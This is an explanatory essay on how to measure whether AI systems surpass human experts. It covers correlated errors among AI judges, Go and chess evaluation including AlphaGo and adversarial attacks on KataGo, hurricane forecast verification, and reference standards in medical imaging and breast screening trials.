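Researchers have often treated agreement between human annotators as the highest score a system could reach. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* notes that many papers assert this without proof, and the example with three independent annotators disproves it. Two annotators agree on 82% of cases, while a perfect system agrees with each annotator on 90%. The annotators agree with each other less often because either of them can be wrong.

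A score above the supposed ceiling would prove that the system has surpassed the experts if errors were independent. A system with accuracy q would then agree with one of these annotators on 0.1 + 0.8q of cases, which exceeds 82% exactly when q exceeds 0.90.

The conclusion fails if the system makes the same mistakes as the experts. The system that is fooled by every misleading shadow agrees with any one radiologist on 96% of scans, while two radiologists agree with each other on 93.6%. Its agreement is higher because it always gives the radiologists' most common answer, including on the scans where that answer is usually wrong.

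### AI judges that match experts better than experts do

Comparisons of this kind are now common for AI judges, which are models that grade other models' output. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models scored hospital diagnoses. The jury came closer to the main expert panels' scores than a second set of human panels did. It may be a good substitute for a second panel, but the comparison gives no evidence that it is better than the main panels, because their scores were the standard.

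Noise among experts can be enough to make an AI judge agree with them more than they agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) had three biomedical experts and an AI judge decide whether answers to medical questions stated certain required facts. Average kappa was 0.59 between the judge and an expert, and 0.48 between two experts. Although the report evaluates their own company's product, Dorm and Vesterbacka describe this as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". Before the experts began, the two had set a minimum level of agreement between experts as a condition for calling any judge adequate. The experts fell short of it, so the report does not call the judge adequate.

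The judge also passed the "alt-test". For each expert, the test compares how closely the judge and the other experts match that expert's answers, with some allowance in the judge's favour. Dorm and Vesterbacka point out that the test gets easier as the experts disagree more, so a panel of careless experts would be the easiest to match.

A comparison can also favour the judge if it measures the judge's agreement with the expert majority but the experts' agreement with one another. A majority vote contains fewer individual mistakes than one expert's answers, so it is easier to match. In the materials study, GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert majority on 80% of the comparisons where both gave a clear answer, while two experts agreed with each other on 86.5%. The model trails despite this advantage, and Okabe and colleagues note that the real gap is probably larger, since a single expert would match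 the majority of the others more often than 86.5%. Where the majority and the score differed, though, the model agreed with the majority on 25 of 27 comparisons.

High overall agreement may come mostly from easy cases. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared AI judges with human examiners on Thai bar-exam essays. Two judges correlated strongly with one examiner across 15 marks, but the correlation came from the 12 marks on which every rater agreed. On the three contested marks, where the examiners split into two camps, both judges gave scores between those of the two camps.

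Measured agreement also depends on the choice of panel. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowd workers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. Both panels were internally consistent, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge's did. The crowd workers' ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with which system had written the summary, so they consistently measured something different from what the experts measured. A panel's internal consistency therefore does not establish that its ratings are correct.

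Adding more AI judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 items. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and their disagreements with the human reference were mostly on the lenient side, by 16 to 1 for GPT-5.5. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models matched the wrong answer of a different kind of AI judge in 73 of the 84 cases where that judge was confidently wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language-inference questions. The panel carried about as much information as two independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

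Real outcomes make it possible to tell shared knowledge from shared error. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked AI judges to predict the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and records which does better. Measured by kappa, judges that used different models or instructions agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the actual results.

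The same paper estimates how many independent votes a panel of such judges is equivalent to. For n votes with average correlation ρ, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The correlations were between 0.34 and 0.51, so 16 votes counted as only about two or three independent ones. A high correlation would be harmless if the judges agreed because they were right, but on these tests they often agreed on the wrong version.

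## Game results against matching expert moves in Go and chess

The rules of a game determine who won, so results can measure a program's skill without relying on expert opinion. Go allows a direct comparison between results and expert agreement, because researchers at the AI company DeepMind measured closely related programs both by how often they chose the human's move and by how often they won. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves, and several may be equally good, so even a perfect player might often fail to match a professional's move.

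### A network trained to match human moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional in the full-sized game. The team first trained a neural network that assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. Training used 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, and raised the probability of the move the human had played. On positions it had not seen, the network's most probable move matched the human's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups.

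At this level, agreement with expert moves was a good guide to strength. Small gains in prediction accuracy produced large gains in play. Manheim similarly says that grandmasters' grades would have ranked early chess programs correctly. However, accuracy did not measure speed. A simpler network matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds, so AlphaGo used it to play simulated games to the end.

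The researchers then copied the main network and trained the copy to win. It played earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead. The best previous network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

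Yet the original network worked better as a part of AlphaGo. The program searches through possible continuations and uses a network to choose which ones to examine. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans pick out a varied set of promising moves, whereas the network trained to win concentrates on a single best one. A game result measures the strength of a complete player, so it is a poor guide to how useful one component will be inside another system.

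### Learning without human moves

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. In each position it searched ahead, and the search usually found better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. The researchers trained the network to prefer the moves the search had favoured and to predict the winner, so the next search started from a better network.

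For comparison, they trained a second network of the same design to predict the human moves in the KGS games, and tested both kinds of network on professional games. In the table, the number of "blocks" indicates the size of the network.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Playing results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | Lost to the self-taught player within that player's first 24 hours of training |
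| Self-taught for 3 days, 20 blocks | 49.0% | Beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0 |
| Self-taught for 40 days, 40 blocks | 51.3% | Beat AlphaGo Master, a later version, by 89 games to 11 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves more accurately but played worse. It had learned from amateurs' games, so a network trained on professionals' games might have predicted their moves even more accurately.

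On the Elo scale of playing strength, explained below, the larger AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. That gap overstates the benefit of learning without human moves, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In separate tests, two design changes each added about 600 points. AlphaGo Master, which had the new design but started from human games, rated 4,858. Comparing the two 20-block networks is fairer, since they differed mainly in what they learned from.

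The larger self-taught network was stronger than the smaller one and also matched professionals' moves more often, presumably because all strong players find many of the same good moves. Agreement was a misleading measure of strength in comparisons between a system that had learned human habits and one that had not, where shared errors matter most.

The researchers also tested how well the networks predicted the winners of the professional games. The smaller self-taught network did better than the human-trained one, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. This is weaker evidence than the games between the programs, because the researchers gave predicting the winner very little weight in training the second network.

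An arbitrary deviator could easily equal AlphaGo Zero's agreement score. Take the human-trained network and replace 5.5% of its moves with random legal ones. It would match professionals about 51.3% of the time, exactly like the larger self-taught network, while wasting about four moves in a typical game. Game results punish this heavily. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against other programs in 2016, but only 77% against the program Crazy Stone when it gave Crazy Stone four free moves at the start. (Wasted moves later in the game usually cost less.)

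### Move 37

The most famous departure from expert play came in March 2016, in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players traditionally considered sound in such a position. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move. One English-language commentator called it very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later described it as "an exceptionally strong, novel idea".

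AlphaGo could choose such a move because the network trained on human play only guides the search. During the search, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers:

average estimated result of the move so far + bonus

AlphaGo's search gives each move a bonus proportional to the probability the human-trained network assigns it, and the bonus shrinks each time the search examines the move. A move that humans would almost never play therefore starts with a tiny bonus and is examined only a few times at first. If those examinations go well, the move's high average result leads the search to examine it more. AlphaGo then plays the move it has examined most often.

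AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one, but the win may be almost no evidence that move 37 was better than a conventional move. Suppose the program would have won 80% of the time after a conventional move and 82% after move 37. The win is then only 1.025 times as likely with move 37 as without it. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 6,000 games from the position with each move. Even those games would measure the move's value only for the players in them, since a move may be good only for a player who knows how to follow it up.

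The match showed that a program could play moves experts took for mistakes and still beat one of the world's best players. Showing that move 37 itself was good requires analysis of the position. Experts' opinions of single moves can also change after the game. In an informal game that the 2016 paper analyses, the European champion Fan Hui made one reply to AlphaGo but later preferred the reply the program had predicted.

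### What an Elo rating measures

An Elo rating turns many game results into one number per player. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 200 points higher has one of about 0.76. After each game, a player's rating commonly changes by a fixed multiple of the actual score minus the expected score. If that multiple is 20, the player rated 200 points higher gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a loss. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implies an expected score of 0.87, close to the 0.89 it achieved in their match.

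The rating formula does not depend on how a player chose its moves. A move that no expert would make raises the rating if it wins more games, even if nobody understands why it works. Random moves lower the rating, because most legal moves in a typical position are worse than the one a strong player would choose. Given enough games, the improver would therefore rate above the imitator, and the imitator above the arbitrary deviator.

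The number of games matters because luck affects each result. While training AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues had each new network play 400 games against the best one so far, and accepted it only if it won more than 55%. A new network as good as the old one would pass this test about 2% of the time. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the size of the lead. A player who wins 100 games out of 100 probably wins at least 97% in the long run, which corresponds to a lead of 600 Elo points or more.

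Only differences between ratings are meaningful. If everyone in a closed pool of players gained 500 points, every expected score would stay the same, so ratings from two pools that never meet are not comparable. The DeepMind researchers linked their programs' ratings to human ratings by including the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Without those matches, they say, AlphaGo's ratings would have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". KataGo is a strong open-source Go program that also learns by playing itself. According to its website, its ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks play only one another.

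*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 with a human record below 3,900. AlphaGo Zero is surely stronger, but the size of the gap depends on a few games between humans and programs much weaker than AlphaGo Zero. As the paper points out, a rating this high can only be measured in games against other programs, because humans would lose every game.

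A handicap can make games between humans and programs informative again. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values that head start at about 17 points of territory. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute while Shin was thinking, whereas Shin had five hours per game. The result gives a rough estimate of the gap in strength under those conditions, but three games are too few for a precise one.

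A program's rating also depends on its hardware and how much time it has to compute. AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with its search, but its network alone, which chose moves without looking ahead, rated 3,055. According to an estimate on the KataGo site, each doubling of speed may add 150 to 250 points.

### How weak players beat KataGo

A rating summarises results against the opponents a player has met. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

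The attacker learned to lure KataGo into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though its training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's. More search helped KataGo only partly, and it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned to carry out the same attack by hand. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

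The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, and no set of Elo ratings can describe this. A 97% score against KataGo implies that the attacker is about 600 points stronger, while KataGo's games against humans place it far above any amateur. Elo assumes that players can be ranked in a single order of strength, but these results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had expected such circles to become rarer among highly skilled players.

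KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. The new versions defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also tried their own defence, training attacker and defender in turn over nine rounds. In the table, "visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move. The researchers estimate that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

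| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The first of these attackers tricked KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition then stopped it from recapturing. All the others used variants of the ring attack. Humans can easily defend against the new rings, which differ only slightly from the old ones, but KataGo's networks did not generalise from one variant to the next. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched deeply.

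Tseng and colleagues (revised January 2025) also tested whether the type of network caused the vulnerability. The vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board from small patches. They trained a Go program built on a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, and the ring attack beat that too. They consider self-play a likelier cause, because a program that practises only against itself never faces an opponent that exploits its weakness.

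KataGo moved to transformers between July and September 2026, and its developers report that the new networks are stronger and more efficient. Those gains were measured in ordinary play, so they do not show that the weakness is gone, and the result with the earlier transformer is a reason to doubt that it is. The most direct test would be to train new attackers against the current networks. If they failed, that would be encouraging but inconclusive, because a better attacker might still succeed.

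### Grading moves with a stronger engine

Since a game result cannot grade a single move, chess players commonly turn to an engine, a program that evaluates positions. Engines give their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Suppose the engine's best move would leave a player ahead by 60 centipawns and the player's actual move leaves a lead of 25. The move has lost 35 centipawns. Average centipawn loss is the mean over all of a player's moves:

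average centipawn loss = sum of (evaluation after the best move − evaluation after the move played) / number of moves

Scoring each move by how much worse it is than the engine's top move has a clear advantage over counting exact matches. An equally good alternative adds nothing to the score, and a slight inaccuracy adds less than a blunder. A human champion who departs from tradition gets full credit if the engine rates the move as highly as its own choice. The measure works well when the engine is much stronger than the players, although a quiet game with few chances to go wrong also produces a low score.

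When an engine is used to measure centipawn loss, it replaces the expert as the standard. The engine's own best moves have zero loss by definition, so no player can score better, even one that regularly beats it. Suppose a stronger program departs from the engine on 10% of moves, and the engine wrongly scores each departure as a 20-centipawn loss. The program's average loss is then 2 centipawns per move. A weaker program that copies the engine but makes a 200-centipawn mistake once every hundred moves has the same average. A match against the engine would distinguish them, because the stronger program would win and the weaker one would lose.

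Evaluators can check the strongest engine's moves against a deeper search by the same engine, which reveals many mistakes. But the deeper search cannot be relied on to reveal blind spots that both searches share, as KataGo's defeats at 10 million positions per move demonstrate. An engine's evaluations may also contradict one another, as researchers have found with the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The strongest engine's playing strength therefore has to be measured in games, preferably against opponents that learned to play in a different way.

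### When matching humans is the goal

Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson introduced the Maia chess project in 2020 to predict what human players will do, including their mistakes. They trained nine networks on games from the website Lichess, each on games by players at a different rating level, from about 1100 to 1900. The networks choose a move without searching ahead.

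The Maia chess networks matched human moves about half the time, more often than Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero did, even when the researchers weakened those engines to play at a human level. A weakened engine's mistakes are not necessarily the ones people make. Each Maia network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near the level it had trained on. A teacher could use such a model to find the errors a student is likely to make, and a learner could use it as a realistic opponent.

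When developers want a system that plays like people of a chosen level, expert or not, agreement with those people's moves measures exactly that. The correct answer is the move the person played, even if it was a blunder. A system that imitates players should therefore rank above one that improves on them, since finding the best move where a club player blunders makes a system a worse model of that player.

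A network trained to imitate players' moves can differ from those players in strength. The Maia chess networks play somewhat better than the people they learned from, because each plays the most common move for its level and so avoids many individual mistakes. The same effect can make a diagnostic system more accurate than the radiologists who labelled its training images.

### Did humans learn from the machines?

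If a program's unusual moves are better, players who study them should improve. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of professional Go players' decisions was fairly stable until a free AlphaGo-style engine appeared in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved the most.

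Other changes in 2017 might explain a rise on their own, so a comparison group helps. The same review describes a study in which Shin and colleagues followed Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new engines. Professionals with access improved significantly, but the army players did not. Human games from 2018 to 2021 also contained more new openings, and novelty was associated with better decisions, which makes it less likely that the players had only memorised the engines' moves.

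This evidence is somewhat circular, because researchers usually measure move quality with an engine. A player who copies an engine's habits will score better on that engine's evaluations even where the habits are bad. This is a modest worry for Go, since the engines beat every human in ordinary even games. Ratings would not settle whether players have improved, because if all professionals improve equally, their results against one another stay the same. Games between players with and without access to engines, or against a fixed program, would be better evidence.

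In a smaller, more direct experiment in chess, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. All four then solved more new positions built on the same ideas than before. AlphaZero's choice counted as the correct answer, so the experiment established that experts could learn its ideas, but not that they won more games as a result.

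A change in style is weaker evidence than better moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026. It measured "tension", or how strongly the fates of different areas of the board depend on one another, and found that professionals now sustain more of it, closer to engines' levels. The rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Higher tension does not necessarily mean better play, since random moves produced the highest tension for most of the game.

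Changes in how experts play also affect agreement scores. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human players' moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017. An unchanged program would thus score higher against today's professionals than against those of 2015. Part of that gain would come from experts adopting moves that the earlier score counted as errors.

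## Scoring against later outcomes in weather forecasting and medical imaging

Few professional tasks end in a win or a loss, but evaluators can check many forecasts and diagnoses against what happens afterwards. Hurricane forecasts are well suited to this because they do not change the storm's path, which satellites and aircraft record. An evaluator can therefore score a program and the official forecasters against the same storm, without asking the forecasters to judge the program's forecast.

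### Scoring hurricane forecasts

Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of the storm's centre and the maximum wind speed at several times from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, the center's staff score each forecast against the "best track", a reconstruction of the storm's path and strength (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same moment.

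Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the center also calculates skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, but not the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025, official Atlantic forecasts for 12 hours ahead were off by an average of 20 nautical miles and had a skill of 52%, which means the baseline was off by an average of about 42 nautical miles. The center compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, so leaving out difficult storms cannot improve a model's average.

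The best track is still a reference standard, since analysts use judgement to smooth out short wobbles in a hurricane's path, and it can be five or ten miles from where the eye actually was. That difference could matter when comparing closely matched forecasts at 12 hours, but hardly at five days, where the official Atlantic error averaged 162 nautical miles. The UK's Met Office usually finds only minor differences in a season's error statistics when it uses positions reported in real time instead of the best track (*Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*).

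This kind of score ranks the three imagined systems correctly. An imitator that copies the official forecast gets the official error, and an improver gets a smaller one. An arbitrary deviator that moves every official position 50 miles in a random direction gets a larger one. If the official root-mean-square error is 100 miles, the deviator's is √(100² + 50²), or about 112 miles.

By this measure, Google DeepMind's weather model has improved on official hurricane track forecasts for two seasons. In 2025 it was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and it beat them from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. Its lead then grew. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that for storms in both oceans up to September 6, DeepMind's track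 forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, while the two were about level on storm strength. According to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report carried by eNCA, the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

The center's official comparison covers guidance available to forecasters before they issue their own forecast. They could have copied DeepMind's track, so any changes they made to it must, on average, have made it less accurate.

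The center deliberately gives up some accuracy. Officials plan evacuations around its forecast, so it prefers to change the forecast gradually rather than let it swing back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track error overall, but its predictions jumped around before they settled. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error does not capture these swings, so the center also measures how much each forecast changes from one cycle to the next.

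Physics-based and AI models clearly disagreed about where Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in October 2026. Lowry (2026) recounts in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the physics-based models, which solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, favoured a landfall towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models favoured Alabama or the Florida panhandle. Isaias came ashore at Destin, Florida. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main physics-based systems predicted it a day or more too late.

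This is better evidence than AlphaGo's win after move 37 because the same event tested both predictions, but it comes from only one storm. Successive forecasts of a storm tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the 240 official Atlantic forecasts of 2025, from 13 named storms, carry much less information than 240 independent ones. The Atlantic had only ten named storms in 2026, and Isaias was the only hurricane (NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026)). This makes DeepMind's results in the busier Pacific and in the previous season an important part of the case for its model.

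### Choosing between radiologists' grades and patients' pain

A track forecast is supposed to predict the storm's position, so position is the right thing to score. Choosing what to score is harder in medicine. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee, a wearing down of the joint, from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may not reflect a cause inside it.

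In 2021, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other American universities tested these explanations by training a neural network mainly to predict patients' reported pain. It also learned to predict the radiologists' grades, which steered it towards medically meaningful features. The researchers had 36,369 observations of 4,172 people, one for each knee at each visit, and set aside 1,295 people for the test. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers calculated how much of the racial gap remained among patients whose knees looked equally bad, first by the radiologists' grades and then by the network's predictions.

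| Measure of severity held equal | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network had apparently found signs of painful disease that the grades leave out. Scoring it by agreement with the grades would have counted those findings as errors. Its predictions also tracked pain within each racial group, so it was not simply recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and guessing more pain. Networks trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets.

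This comparison is evidence against the grading scale, but it does not establish that the network reads X-rays better than radiologists, because the radiologists were applying the scale and had not been asked to predict pain. The network's predictions were also weak for individuals, explaining 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

Pain is a sensible target because it is a main reason for replacing a knee, and patients know better than anyone how much they have. Radiologists' opinions also can't bias this measure. But reported pain depends on much besides the knee. A network given only the X-ray can't use most of these other factors, but it could use some indirectly, for instance by inferring a patient's weight from the image. The researchers looked for such shortcuts and found no evidence of them, though they could not identify which features of the knee the network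 was using. Among patients who started with equal pain, those for whom the network predicted worse pain were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

For decisions about surgery, however, pain is a proxy for the outcome that matters, which is whether the operation would help. Selecting patients by the network's measure instead of the radiologists' grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%. Nobody in the study operated on those extra patients, so their pain scores are a reason to test the new rule but not yet to adopt it.

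### What counts as the truth about a scan

Developers of imaging systems more often want to know whether a disease is present. They can choose among several reference standards, only some of which can show that a system was right when the person who first read the scan was wrong.

| Reference standard | When it can credit a beneficial disagreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One reader's label | Never, if that reader is the expert in question | Contains all of the reader's mistakes |
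| Panel that discusses and settles disputed cases | When the panel corrects the first reader | Members see the same image and may share errors |
| A different kind of scan | When the disease shows up on it | Has blind spots of its own |
| Biopsy | When somebody takes a sample from the right place | Exists only for patients a doctor chose to test |
| Follow-up through later visits or a cancer registry | When the disease is diagnosed later | Takes years, and the disease may have begun after the scan |

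Evaluators of breast screening usually combine biopsy with follow-up. Biopsy shows whether the women doctors investigated had cancer, and follow-up reveals some of the cancers in women they sent home. An interval cancer is one that comes to light after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes their rate as a key indicator of a screening programme's quality.

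Radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, according to estimates in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The rest were invisible then or had not begun, so an interval cancer does not prove that somebody misread the scan. An evaluator who waits only a few months will count many overlooked tumours as healthy tissue, but waiting many years means blaming the system for tumours that did not exist when it read the scan.

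### When humans decide which outcomes get recorded

Biopsy is also limited because doctors take samples only from patients they already suspect of having a disease. The records therefore show the correct diagnosis mostly for cases that a human found suspicious, and more accurate laboratories cannot fix this. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects any field in which an expert's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. In medical treatment, for example, nobody can look up how patients would have fared on a drug that doctors rarely gave.

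Suppose radiologists recall 80 women for further tests, and biopsies find cancer in 20. The improver flags the same 80 women and 20 more, of whom 5 have cancers that the radiologists overlooked. The arbitrary deviator flags the 80 and another 20 picked at random, none of whom has cancer. Since the radiologists sent all the extra women home, in the records both systems appear to have found 20 cancers and raised 20 more false alarms than the imitator, which flags only the original 80. The imitator also appears to have missed no cancers.

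Follow-up breaks the tie if some of the overlooked cancers are later diagnosed. If 3 of the 5 cause symptoms within two years, the improver has found 23 known cancers, and the records now show that the other two systems missed 3. Real systems do flag many such cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* retrospectively analyzed mammograms from Norway and found that about 45% of interval cancers had received the AI's top score at the earlier screening. If about a tenth of all mammograms received that score, as its developers intend, about 10% of interval cancers would have received it by chance.

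A high score does not prove that the AI detected the cancer, because it may have reacted to a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. To address this, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer to check whether the AI had marked the right place and whether the tumour had been visible. This makes the result more trustworthy but relies on expert opinion again, so the AI would still get no credit for detecting a cancer from a sign that only it could use.

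Another approach relies on differences between doctors. Suppose two doctors are each randomly assigned 1,000 patients. The first tests 300 and finds 60 cases of a disease, while the second tests 200 and finds 45. An evaluator can take the first doctor's 300 tested patients, whose results are all known, and have the system drop the 100 it ranks least likely to be ill. If the remaining 200 include 55 of the cases, the system has chosen better than the second doctor with the same number of tests. Economists have applied the same idea to bail, where nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The method cannot evaluate the system's choice of patients whom even the doctor who tests the most would not test, including those whose cancer only the AI would detect.

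To confirm cancers that only an AI detects, somebody has to investigate cases that humans have cleared. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high AI score was enough to send a mammogram to the radiologists' consensus discussion, even if no radiologist had picked it out. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that AI alone performed on a par with two radiologists in the study. But radiologists at the discussion still decided whom to recall, so they could dismiss a cancer that only the AI had detected.

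In the ScreenTrustMRI trial (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*), researchers invited women whose mammograms radiologists had declared clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They randomly assigned the volunteers to have an MRI scan or not. MRI can reveal tumours that a mammogram does not show, so finding a cancer no longer depended on whether a radiologist had seen anything suspicious on the mammogram. The scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 16.5 in an earlier trial that selected women for their dense breast tissue.

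The AI's disagreements with the radiologists were therefore far from random, and the AI was right in many of them. The comparison with the earlier trial is rough because the two trials recruited different women. Also scanning some women with clear mammograms and low scores would test the AI's selection better. Random assignment lets the researchers find out, by following both groups for 27 months, whether the extra scans prevent advanced cancers, which they can't learn from counting the tumours found.

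### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

A randomised trial can also avoid the selective labels problem by comparing whole groups. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. The researchers could count the cancers that surfaced later in each group, including those in women who had not been recalled, without having to find out which of the AI's warnings were right.

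*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start and turned on the AI's marks for suspicious areas at the end of their own reading. They were instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read, so that the better readers would not all end up in one group.

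Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44% fewer readings. Detecting more cancers is promising, but some of them might never have caused harm, so the researchers had chosen interval cancers as the main outcome.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported that result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 (82 cases), compared with 1.76 per 1,000 (93 cases) without it. The ratio between the rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

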